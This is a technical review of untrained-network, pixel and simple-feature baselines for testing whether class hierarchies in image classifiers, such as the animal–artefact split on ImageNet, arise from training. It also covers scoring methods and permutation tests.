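# Untrained-network and pixel baselines for class hierarchies in image classifiers

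## How class hierarchies are read out of image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". When researchers examine which labels a classifier treats as alike, they often find a tree that a person might have drawn, with animals on one branch and artefacts on another, and with dogs apart from birds further down. This tree is a class hierarchy, a nested grouping in which classes on the same branch are more alike. Photographs of dogs resemble one another before any program has learned anything, so the tree may not come entirely from learning. To check, researchers use control comparisons, or baselines. They repeat the analysis on the raw pixel values (a pixel baseline), on fixed image measurements such as colour histograms (a simple-feature baseline), or on a network of the same design whose weights are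 still random (an untrained network), and look at how much of the tree remains.

### Layers, features and scores

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer outputs for an image is that image's feature vector at that layer. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the weights form small filters that slide over the image, so a filter for a slanted edge responds to the edge wherever it appears. During training, the weights are adjusted on labelled images to raise the score of the correct label. One pass through all the training images is an epoch.

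The penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores. If it gives the feature vector $z$, the score of class $k$ is

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is a vector of readout weights, one such vector for each class, and $b_k$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The standard training objective, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At equal confidence, a network that takes a German shepherd for a husky pays the same penalty as one that takes it for a dishrag. Nothing in the objective asks for dogs to sit together, which is why a tidy tree calls for an explanation at all.

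### WordNet and the ImageNet classes

To judge whether a tree looks human, an analyst needs a reference hierarchy, an outside standard for which classes belong together. For image classifiers this is usually WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets and links each set to more general and more specific ones. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) gives the example of "dog", a hypernym (more general term) of "bulldog" and "spitz". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, built their image database on this structure. Most later work uses a subset of 1,000 classes from the yearly ImageNet competition, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Because the classes are nodes in WordNet, the distance between any two can be measured, for example by counting the links on the shortest path between them.

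WordNet, however, groups classes by meaning, which does not always match how they look. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) point out in *NBDT* that WordNet places birds nearer to cats than to planes, although a bird photographed against the sky looks more like a plane. WordNet also has no node for a shared setting, such as the water around fish and boats. The image labels have faults too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that the class "tiger cat" in practice contains striped tabbies, oncillas and tigers. *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026) found that cutting the tree at a fixed depth produces clusters of severely uneven size. A classifier's grouping may therefore differ from WordNet's because of flaws in WordNet.

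### Three sources of a class similarity matrix

Every method of drawing the tree starts from a class similarity matrix, a table that gives each pair of classes a number for how similarly the system treats them. There are three common ways to fill it.

The first method is to count mistakes. In a confusion matrix, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of images of class $i$ that the classifier labels as class $j$. The matrix need not be symmetric. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) found that one network's earlier layers led to flatfish being mistaken for men, but not men for flatfish, because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding his catch. Clustering needs a single distance for each pair of classes, so methods such as *DecisioNet* (2022) first convert the confusions into a symmetric distance matrix. This method also requires enough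 errors to analyze. When Fröhlich and colleagues trained a vision transformer to almost 100% accuracy on its training images, it made too few confusions on those images to interpret.

A class mean is the average feature vector of all images of one class at a given layer, and the distance between two class means measures how dissimilar the classes are. This distance requires no class scores, so it can be computed at any layer, on raw pixels or in an untrained network. Class means are therefore the easiest source of dissimilarities to pair with a baseline. An average doesn't show the spread within a class, so Malashin and colleagues used a finer measure. They sampled images from both classes and measured how often an image of one had a close neighbour among the images of the other.

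Very late in training, networks can enter a state called neural collapse, in which the penultimate-layer feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point. The class means also become equally far apart, so the distances between them no longer show which classes belong together in a tree. According to Malashin and colleagues, the broad groups appear first, the finer ones follow, and collapse then removes the relations between classes from that layer. An analyst who looks only at the final epoch may therefore miss a hierarchy that was clear earlier.

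Readout weights are the third source. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, treat the vector $w_i$ as a template for class $i$ and take the cosine of the angle between two templates as the similarity of their classes:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

Comparing classes by their readout weights is fast because it needs no test images. But it is the method least suited to an untrained network, whose readout weights are random and do not depend on any images.

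### From a matrix to a tree

The usual method is agglomerative clustering. It starts with each class in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters and recomputes the distances until one cluster is left. The record of these merges is the tree. Suppose the distance between dog and cat is 0.2, the distance between truck and ship is 0.3, and every distance between an animal and a vehicle is 0.8. The algorithm joins dog with cat, then truck with ship, and finally the two pairs. Once clusters contain more than one class, the analyst also needs a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two clusters. Ward linkage, for instance, selects the merge that least increases the spread within clusters.

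Wan and colleagues applied this to readout weights. They scaled each class's weight vector to length one, clustered the vectors, and gave every inner node the average of the weights below it. They named each node after the nearest WordNet ancestor that all its classes share, so a node above "dog" and "cat" is named "mammal". *HCL-FF* (2026) builds its hierarchy the same way, with Ward linkage.

Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any input. If all the distances in the example happened by chance to lie between 0.50 and 0.51, the algorithm would still make three merges and return a tree. The tree also depends on the choice of distance. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) shows a tree for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, built from a small network using Euclidean distance, and describes it as hard to justify.

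Instead of building a tree, an analyst can reorder the matrix's rows and columns so that similar classes are next to each other. Groups of classes then appear as dark square blocks along the diagonal, with smaller blocks nested inside larger ones. The best-known claim about class hierarchies in CNNs is based on this kind of picture.

### The blocks in the ImageNet confusion matrix

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, took publicly available CNNs trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ran them on the validation images, and reordered the confusion matrices by similarity. Each matrix had two large blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices, which together contained more than 98% of all misclassifications. Smaller blocks inside these two held most of the remaining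 structure. Ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping, which somewhat surprised the researchers because the networks had not used the hierarchy in training.

The 98% is far above the roughly 50% expected by chance. With two blocks of 500 classes each, about half of the errors would fall within the same block as the true class even if they were spread at random over all other classes. But chance is a weak baseline, since a classifier that sorted pictures by little more than background colour might beat it too.

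The study also examined when in training and in which layers the groups arise. The researchers trained AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 competition, and plotted the confusion matrix after the first, second and last epochs. The major blocks were visible after one epoch, subgroups emerged in the second, and by the end the remaining confusions were mostly within narrow groups. Neurons in the early layers settled in the first two epochs, and those in deeper layers settled later. The researchers also trained a linear classifier (a fresh set of readout weights) on each layer's features and examined its confusions. Early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the output layer, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. Separating individual classes required the deeper layers. In GoogLeNet, a later and deeper CNN, no neuron in an early block of layers responded specifically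 to wheeled vehicles, while some neurons in a later block did.

Alsallakh and colleagues also used the hierarchy to train a modified AlexNet, adding side branches that sorted images into broad groups at early layers and finer ones at later layers. The share of images whose correct label was missing from the top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. They attribute the whole gain to the hierarchy, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the only other network in their results table is the standard AlexNet. Side branches give early layers a more direct training signal whatever the groups are, and a run with arbitrary groups of the same sizes would have shown how much of the gain came from that signal.

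The more serious gap in the paper's account of where the blocks come from is that it has no untrained-network or pixel baseline. Its only sentence on the network before training states that a random model gives a uniform confusion matrix, without a picture or number to support this. The first matrix shown is from after epoch one, when AlexNet had already processed about 1.2 million labelled images.

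Even if the sentence is right, it is weak evidence about the features, because a confusion matrix depends on both the features and the readout. In an untrained network the readout is random, so the output unit for "husky" has no connection with huskies, and the confusions would look meaningless even if the features kept every dog close to every other dog. The fair test is to keep the random features fixed, train only a linear classifier on them, and then draw the matrix. The researchers used this method, but only on trained layers.

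*Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2018 follow-up by Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, attributes the early separation of broad groups to low-level features such as straight edges and patterned texture. Untrained image measurements can also pick up edges and texture, which makes the omission matter more.

### Similar blocks without a deep network

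Alsallakh and colleagues remark that Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) had seen something similar after comparing several classifiers on ImageNet, and had concluded that visual categories are naturally hierarchical. The 2010 paper, *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, predates the wide use of deep networks in image classification. Its confusion matrix covers 7,404 classes in WordNet order. The two most visible blocks correspond roughly to animals and artefacts, with finer blocks inside them.

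The classifier behind that matrix had no learned layers. It described each image with SIFT features, which use a fixed procedure to record the directions of edges in small patches. It matched every patch to the nearest of 1,000 standard patches, counted the matches in different regions of the image, and passed the counts to a trained linear-style classifier for each class. Only the standard patches and the final classifiers were learned, and the steps between them did not adapt to the labels. The best method classified 6.4% of images correctly on the full set of 10,184 categories, which is very low by later standards, but the errors still fell into blocks.

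Two such blocks can therefore appear without deep feature learning, though this result does not show that they can appear without any learning. Deng and colleagues do not report what percentage of errors fall inside the blocks, so their result cannot be compared directly with the 98% from 2017. They also describe a fainter "plaid" pattern of stripes across the matrix, which suggests that WordNet order and visual confusion only partly agree.

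Deng and colleagues ran four methods on collections of fungi, hoofed animals, vehicles and mixed classes. All four ranked the collections in the same order of difficulty, and collections whose classes lie close together in WordNet were harder. One method fits no weights. It summarises each image with GIST, a fixed description of a scene's overall layout, and looks up the most similar stored images. Its agreement with the others suggests that much of the similarity between related classes is in the photographs themselves.

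### Where a grouping can come from

A tree or a block pattern in a trained classifier can have four sources, and each needs its own control.

The first source is image statistics, which all the other sources build on. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that a network often confused maple trees with oaks. They suspected leaf colour played a part, since the maples in the dataset are often red or yellow and the oaks are mostly green. They recoloured five photographs of each, and changing the oaks' colours consistently lowered the probability of "oak tree". Alsallakh and colleagues found that colour matters for whole groups of classes. On greyscale images, GoogLeNet's precision fell by 60% for fruits but did not change for electronic equipment. Pixel and simple-feature baselines isolate this source because they retain the image statistics without involving a network.

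The architecture may contribute to the hierarchy before training begins. Convolutional filters and pooling layers process similar images in similar ways even when the weights are random. An untrained network's result reflects both this effect and the image statistics, so the architecture's contribution is the difference between that result and the pixel baseline's.

The analyst's choices can also affect the result. The software of Alsallakh and colleagues lets the user pick the reordering algorithm, set the number of blocks, hide the diagonal and switch to a logarithmic colour scale, and the user accepts a proposed subdivision if it looks plausible. The 2017 paper reports two main blocks, and the 2018 follow-up marks three (organisms, artefacts and food). *The Loss Kernel* (2025), which measures similarity between images in a different way, also presents a block pattern after sorting by WordNet.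 An order fixed in advance cannot create blocks, but it draws attention to the groups the analyst expected. Fröhlich and colleagues saw a clear split between natural and man-made classes after one epoch, but caution that part of it reflects the unequal sizes of the two groups. Analysts can control for these effects by running the same procedure on shuffled class labels, as permutation tests do, or on random groups of matching size, as Malashin and colleagues did.

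The remaining factor is learning, and the control for it is the untrained network, which differs from the trained one only in its weights. Training curves that begin after the first epoch are a poor substitute. Malashin and colleagues found that several architectures reach nearly their final accuracy on broad WordNet groups within the early epochs, well before they do so on single classes. Training may build the broad groups first, or the random features may already have partly separated animals from artefacts, so that the readout only had to learn the boundary. A linear classifier trained on the untrained network's frozen features would help to decide between these explanations.

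## Scoring a hierarchy and setting the chance level

Comparing a trained network with a baseline requires a score for how well each class similarity matrix fits the reference hierarchy. Comparing their trees by eye is not enough, because agglomerative clustering produces a complete tree even from noise. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) illustrate this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with 100 points drawn from a single round cloud. They clustered the points by average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two clusters, and cut the tree into three clusters. The three centres were well separated even though the cloud had no groups. Across 2,000 such clouds, a standard test for a difference between two cluster centres gave far more false positives than its nominal rate, because the algorithm had already selected groups that were far apart.

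Splitting the data did not remove the false positives. Gao and colleagues clustered one part of the points, assigned the rest to the resulting clusters and tested only the rest, but the assignment again sorted points by position. The same error can occur when someone draws a network's tree, names its top branches "animals" and "artefacts", and then tests whether the branches differ.

Some tests do account for the clustering step. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) fits a single Gaussian to the observations under one node of the tree, simulates 1,000 datasets from it, clusters each in the same way, and counts how often the simulated split is as strong as the real one. In the paper's toy example, a node that joined groups of 43 and 53 points had a p-value of 0.020 when strength was measured by the height of the merge. *Hierarchical Clustering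 With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) obtains a p-value for every merge by adding a little randomness to the choice of which clusters to join. Such tests can show that a branch is more than noise, but a real branch may still be unrelated to the distinction between animals and artefacts. To check whether it is related, the analyst fixes the reference hierarchy before looking at the tree and then measures how well the two agree.

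### Four scores on six classes

Suppose a network gives these similarities for six classes (the numbers are invented):

| | dog | horse | car | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| dog | | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| horse | | | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| car | | | | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| truck | | | | | 0.60 |

The reference hierarchy puts cat, dog and horse in one group and car, truck and ship in the other. Six of the 15 pairs are within a group and nine are between groups. The network's similarities mostly match this division, except that horse and truck have a higher similarity (0.55) than car and ship (0.50).

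**Within-group minus between-group similarity** is the simplest score. If $W$ is the set of within-group pairs, $B$ the set of between-group pairs and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of classes $i$ and $j$, then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{(i,j)\in W} s_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B} s_{ij}$$

Here the two means are 0.70 and 0.30, so $\Delta = 0.40$. However, $\Delta$ depends on the scale of the similarities. If raw pixels gave the same pattern compressed into the range from 0.90 to 1.00, $\Delta$ would be 0.04. Dividing $\Delta$ by the standard deviation of all the entries removes this dependence and gives about 1.7 in both cases.

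**Rank correlation with the reference** removes the scale by using only the order of the pairs. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 for a within-group pair and 0 for a between-group pair. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number by its rank and correlates the ranks:

$$\rho_S = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(s_{ij}),\ \mathrm{rank}(r_{ij})\big)$$

The example gives 0.82. A network with no misplaced pair would reach only 0.85, because the reference has only two values and the resulting ties keep the correlation below 1. Goodman and Kruskal's coefficient avoids this ceiling by ignoring ties. It is $(C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ is the number of comparisons in which the two orders agree and $D$ is the number in which they disagree. Comparing each of the six within-group pairs with each of the nine between-group pairs gives 54 comparisons, of which 53 agree, so the coefficient is 52/54, or 0.96. *A comparative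 study of divisive hierarchical clustering algorithms* (2015) argues that rank measures are preferable for trees because users attend to the groups and subgroups more than to exact distances. A graded reference, such as path length in WordNet, has fewer ties and also gives credit for placing cat nearer to dog than to horse.

The same calculation can compare two systems if the second system's table replaces the reference. This is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates their pairwise dissimilarities over the same items. The items may be classes or single images, and the second system may be a person, a brain recording or another network. If one table holds similarities and the other holds distances, good agreement produces a negative correlation.

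**Cophenetic correlation** measures how faithfully a tree reproduces the distances from which the algorithm built it. Take $d_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$ as the distance between two classes, and let $t_{ij}$ be the height at which the tree first joins them. With $\bar d$ and $\bar t$ for the averages,

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\ \sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}$$

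Average linkage joins cat with dog at height 0.10, car with truck at 0.20, horse with the other animals at 0.30, ship with the other vehicles at 0.45, and the two groups at 0.70. The cophenetic correlation is 0.88, so the tree is a fair summary of the table.

This figure does not measure agreement with human categories, because its formula contains no reference hierarchy. Suppose five of the classes all had similarity 0.70 to one another and the ship had 0.10 to each of them. A tree would fit those distances perfectly, with $c = 1$, yet $\Delta$ for animals against vehicles would be zero. *A Quantitative Clustering Approach to Ultrametricity in Spin Glasses* found a similar effect in disordered magnets, where every state has an equally likely mirror image. With the mirror images included, the cophenetic correlation was always above 0.97, whatever finer structure the states had. The value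 also depends on the linkage rule. *Versatile linkage* (2019) ran several rules on the same data, and one that produced almost flat trees scored close to 0. In spaces with very many dimensions, even random points have tree-like distances, and *On the ultrametric generated by random distribution of points in Euclidean spaces* (2015) extends this result to points with weakly correlated coordinates.

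Joining heights can still help in a comparison with a reference. *Ultrametric Component Analysis with Application to Analysis of Text and of Emotion* (2013) describes correlating the heights in one tree with those in another as the most widely used way to compare two hierarchies. However, this correlation tends to overstate how well the network matches the reference. In the six-class example, the ordinary correlation with the two-group reference is 0.81 for the raw similarities and 0.93 for the tree. The tree scores higher because it gives all nine between-group pairs the same height, which hides the similarity of horse and truck. A trained network scored from its tree would therefore not be comparable with a baseline scored from its raw similarity table.

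**Odd-one-out triplet accuracy** comes from experiments in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. The network's choice is the item left over once its most similar pair has been set aside. Over a set $T$ of triplets,

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of triplets where the network's choice matches the reference}}{|T|}$$

Guessing the odd one out of three classes is right one third of the time. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, use this task to score vision models against human choices. The six classes form 20 triplets, and 18 of them have two items from one group and one from the other. The network gets all 18 right. The horse–truck pair doesn't lower this score because a triplet only compares pairs that share a class, and horse–truck shares none with car–ship. If an untrained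 network also gets all 18 right, the score can't show any improvement from training, so the analyst needs harder triplets, such as cat, dog and horse, with human answers as the standard.

### Permutation nulls and their smallest p-values

A score of 0.40 or 0.82 means little until one knows what a meaningless grouping would get. The permutation null supplies this. The analyst keeps the similarity table fixed, deals the class names into random groups of the same sizes, recomputes the score, and repeats. If $b$ of $m$ random groupings score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

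$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds one to both $b$ and $m$. The real grouping is one of the possible groupings, so no permutation test can show that the observed score had zero probability. Many researchers use $b/m$ instead, which can be zero and gives too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, using $b/m$ gives a false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The error matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none with a real effect, and 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. A study that used $b/m$ to test every node of a 1,000-class tree in every layer of a network would have the same problem.

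The number of different groupings sets a floor under $p$ that more shuffling cannot lower. There are 20 ways to choose three classes out of six, but choosing the animals and choosing the vehicles give the same split, so only 10 distinct splits exist:

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3} = 10$$

In the example, the real split has $\Delta = 0.40$, and the next best, which puts cat, dog and car against horse, truck and ship, has $\Delta = 0.09$. Despite this gap, the real split's p-value is 1/10, because six classes can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. It would be 1/10 even if every within-group similarity were 1 and every between-group similarity were 0. Ten thousand random shuffles would not lower it, since about a thousand of them would reproduce the real split.

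CIFAR-10 has six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). Because the groups differ in size, no split counts twice. There are $\binom{10}{4} = 210$ possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/210, just under 0.005. Adding levels to the reference also lowers the smallest possible p-value. If the six-class reference also pairs cat with dog and car with truck, there are 90 distinct ways to place the names on the tree instead of 10. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow so many groupings that only the number of shuffles limits how small $p$ can be.

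The analyst also has to shuffle whole classes, moving each one's row and column together. This preserves the dependence between the 15 pairs in the example, which arises because each class appears in five of them. A textbook table for rank correlations assumes independence, and would give $\rho_S = 0.82$ a p-value below 0.001, where the permutation test gives 0.1. Shuffling single images between classes would also make the test too easy to pass. It would break up the classes themselves, so any features that kept photographs of cats together could pass, whether or not they placed cats near dogs.

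Cophenetic correlation is the only one of the four scores that this procedure cannot test. Renaming the classes leaves the distances and the tree unchanged, so $c$ is the same in every shuffle. Testing it requires simulated data without groups, as in the test by Kimes and colleagues.

### Why unrelated tables can look alike

Some scores are well above zero by chance. The cosine that compares two classes' readout weights can also compare two whole tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. Its numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and if no entry is negative, these products cannot cancel out. For two long lists of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine is about 0.75. Filus and Żarski rescale both class similarity matrices to the range 0 to 1 before they take the cosine, so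 their alignment index also has a chance level above zero.

The ten splits of the six-class example show how much the chance level varies between scores:

| Score | Real split | Average over all ten splits |
|---|---|---|
| Within minus between ($\Delta$) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0 |
| Triplet accuracy | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Cosine with the 0/1 reference | 0.85 | 0.56 |

None of the ten splits has a cosine below 0.49, so a cosine of 0.85 indicates weaker agreement than it may seem to. One remedy is to subtract the average shuffled score and rescale the remainder so that perfect agreement stays at 1. For the cosine this gives $(0.85-0.56)/(1-0.56)$, or 0.66. Mahner and colleagues apply the same idea to nonnegative image scores, shuffling the order of the images in one model's table so that each column keeps its values but they no longer match the images. Another remedy is to subtract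 each table's mean before taking the cosine, which turns it into an ordinary correlation with a chance level of zero.

### Inflation by width and depth

Centring does not protect every score from inflation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), cited in the related-work section of Mahner and colleagues' paper, finds that similarity scores rise with network size. It attributes the inflation to width (the number of features in a layer) and depth (the number of layers).

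Width matters most for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how well two centred similarity tables of the same images agree. For $n$ images, let $X$ and $Y$ hold the feature vectors of two networks, one row per image, with each column's mean subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

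where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The top line adds up a squared covariance for every pairing of a feature in one network with a feature in the other. Two unrelated features still have a small covariance in any finite sample, and squaring makes it positive. For independent features of unit variance, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected sum of squared covariances is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths. After normalisation, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as $d/n$ as long as the width $d$ is small compared with $n$.

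For two sets of independent Gaussian features, each with $d$ features measured on $n$ images, the chance level of CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many features as images. The chance level is much higher for class hierarchies, because an analysis of class means has only one row per class. With the ten CIFAR-10 class means and 512 independent features, two unrelated networks would score about 0.98. Features in real networks are correlated, which lowers the effective width and so reduces the inflation, but a high CKA between two sets of ten class means is still very weak evidence of similarity.

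The inflation also affects networks that do share something. Gröger and colleagues show that if the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value still climbs towards 1 as width increases and the number of images stays fixed. Their theory predicts that scores built on all pairwise distances drift with width, but in their simulations the chance level of RSA stayed near zero at every width. For scores that compare nearest neighbours, if each item has $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, two unrelated systems share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of them on average. This fraction is negligible for thousands of images, but one third for three neighbours among ten classes.

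Depth inflates scores through selection. Researchers often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. The maximum of many chance values is higher than a typical one, and it rises with the number of pairs. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. RSA has no immunity here. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum CKA scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the effect. Their solution is to apply one shuffle of the images to all layers at once, take the maximum over the shuffled scores, and compare the real maximum with those shuffled maxima. The same rule holds for hierarchy scores. A researcher who reports the trained network's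 best layer has to search the untrained network's layers in the same way.

To put the scores on one scale, Gröger and colleagues pool the observed score with the shuffled ones, take the value $\tau$ that marks the top 5%, and compute

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Scores that a shuffle could easily produce become 0, and perfect agreement stays at 1. With six classes and only ten possible splits, however, the top 5% contains less than one split, so $\tau$ equals the highest score and even a perfect hierarchy would get 0.

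They then used the correction to re-examine the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but barely changed it for a nearest-neighbour score, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs were significant, most of them at about 0.002, the smallest value that 500 shuffles allow. The p-values showed that every pair had something in common, but not how strongly each pair agreed.

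### Any structure, or structure that needed training

A permutation null and an untrained network answer different questions. Shuffling the class names shows what score to expect if the similarity table had no relation to the reference hierarchy. Beating it establishes that the table contains some of the reference's structure, wherever that structure came from. Raw pixels may beat the shuffles too. The question of whether the grouping needed training calls for the training gap, the trained network's score minus a baseline's score under the same procedure:

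$$\text{training gap} = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{baseline}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rank correlation for the animal–vehicle split of CIFAR-10 is 0.80 for a trained network, 0.60 for an untrained one and 0.35 for pixels. In all three cases, this split could score higher than the other 209, giving the same p-value of 1/210. The test would then detect structure in each case but not show where it came from. The training gap is 0.20 against the untrained network and 0.45 against pixels, so most of the trained network's score was present before training.

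The subtraction is only fair if the two scores have the same chance level, and with CKA they often do not. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, has 2,048 features. The effective difference in dimension is much smaller because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but it can still raise or lower the baseline for reasons unrelated to class structure. Each score therefore needs its own permutation correction before the subtraction. A rank correlation with the reference avoids most of this problem, provided that both systems use the same classes, images and distance measure.

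The permutation test is still needed when the gap is large. If the six-class network scored 0.82 after training and 0.10 before, the gap would be 0.72, but a permutation test of the trained score could not give a p-value below 0.1. With so few classes, a different choice of animals and vehicles might also have produced a very different gap.

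## Class groupings already present in pixels and simple image features

The photographs and the way the analyst prepares and compares them affect how much of the reference hierarchy appears in a class similarity matrix made from pixels alone.

### Building a pixel baseline

The analyst resizes the same images that went into the trained network to one size. At 32 by 32 pixels, a colour image becomes a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The later steps treat this list as a feature vector.

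Image size matters because a pixel comparison matches each position only with the same position in the other image. If an image is a row of eight pixels, all 0 except for one bright pixel of value 1, moving the bright pixel one place gives a squared distance of 2 between the old and new images. The squared distance from either image to an all-black row is only 1, so the original is closer to the black row than to its shifted copy. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, a study of how visual similarity relates to similarity in WordNet, Brust and Denzler (2018) mention this sensitivity to shifts as a shortcoming of pixel distances. Shrinking the images averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces the effect but loses fine detail.

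Next comes centring, which subtracts the average image from every image. It makes no difference to Euclidean distances, but it can reverse a comparison by cosine. Suppose two numbers stand for each class, the average blueness of the upper and lower halves of its photographs (the values are invented):

| | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| aeroplane | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ship | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| deer | 0.4 | 0.2 |
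| frog | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without centring, the cosine is 0.991 between aeroplane and ship and 0.998 between aeroplane and frog, so the aeroplane seems closer to the frog. Lists of positive numbers have high cosines whatever they describe. After subtracting the average, (0.55, 0.50), the cosine is 0.91 between aeroplane and ship and −1 between aeroplane and frog.

Some analysts then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the images vary most, and keep only the first few dozen or few hundred. In photographs, the leading directions mostly describe broad patterns such as a light top over a dark bottom. PCA reduces computation and removes noise, but it discards faint detail such as the texture of fur. Analysts can also rescale the kept components to equal variance, which changes which differences between images count most.

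The analyst then averages the images of each class. Dogs face left or right and stand near or far, so the average of many dog photographs is a blur, and only what recurs in the same place survives. That is often the background. An alternative is to compare every image of one class with every image of the other and average the results, but this measures something else. If $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the class means, and $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the average squared distances of the images from their own class mean, then

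$$\text{average squared distance} = \lVert \mu_x-\mu_y\rVert^2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Averaging squared distances over all image pairs can make two classes seem closer just because the images in one of them vary little. Suppose the squared distance between class means is 2 for cat and dog and 6 for cat and ship, and the spread within each class is 50 for cats, 50 for dogs and 30 for ships. The average over all image pairs adds both classes' spreads to the squared distance between their means, which gives 102 for cat and dog and 86 for cat and ship. Cats then seem closer to ships than to dogs, because the ship photographs vary less. Brust and Denzler average over all image pairs, so their pixel measures can be affected in this way.

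Finally, the analyst fills in the class similarity matrix and scores it exactly as for the trained network, because applying PCA to only the baseline or only the network would affect the training gap.

### Fixed image measurements

A simple-feature baseline replaces pixels with hand-designed measurements. Most of these change little when the image shifts slightly, and each loses a different kind of information.

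| Feature | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | The share of the image in each range of colour | Shape and position |
| Edge-orientation histogram | How much edge runs in each direction | Colour, and which edges form one outline |
| Spatial-frequency spectrum | The strength of coarse and fine patterns in each direction | The position of everything |
| GIST | Edge strength by direction and scale in each cell of a coarse grid | Detail within a cell |
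| Early visual cortex model | Responses of edge filters of several sizes and directions | Whole objects, and large changes of viewpoint |

*Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (Deselaers and Ferrari, 2011) uses two features from this table and a third based on small patches. Its GIST descriptor divides each of three colour planes into a 4-by-4 grid and measures edges at three scales, in eight, eight and four directions respectively, which gives 20 measurements in each of 48 cells, or 960 numbers. The third feature sorts small patches into 2,000 standard types and counts how many fall into each, much as the classifier of Deng and colleagues (2010) did with 1,000 types.

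For histograms, Deselaers and Ferrari used the chi-squared distance. In its usual form, for two histograms $h$ and $g$, it is

$$\chi^2(h,g) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(h_k-g_k)^2}{h_k+g_k}$$

The division gives rare colours more weight. A change from 1% to 3% of the image adds 25 times as much to the distance as a change from 49% to 51%. A small patch of an unusual colour, such as the orange of a life jacket, can therefore affect a colour baseline out of proportion to its size.

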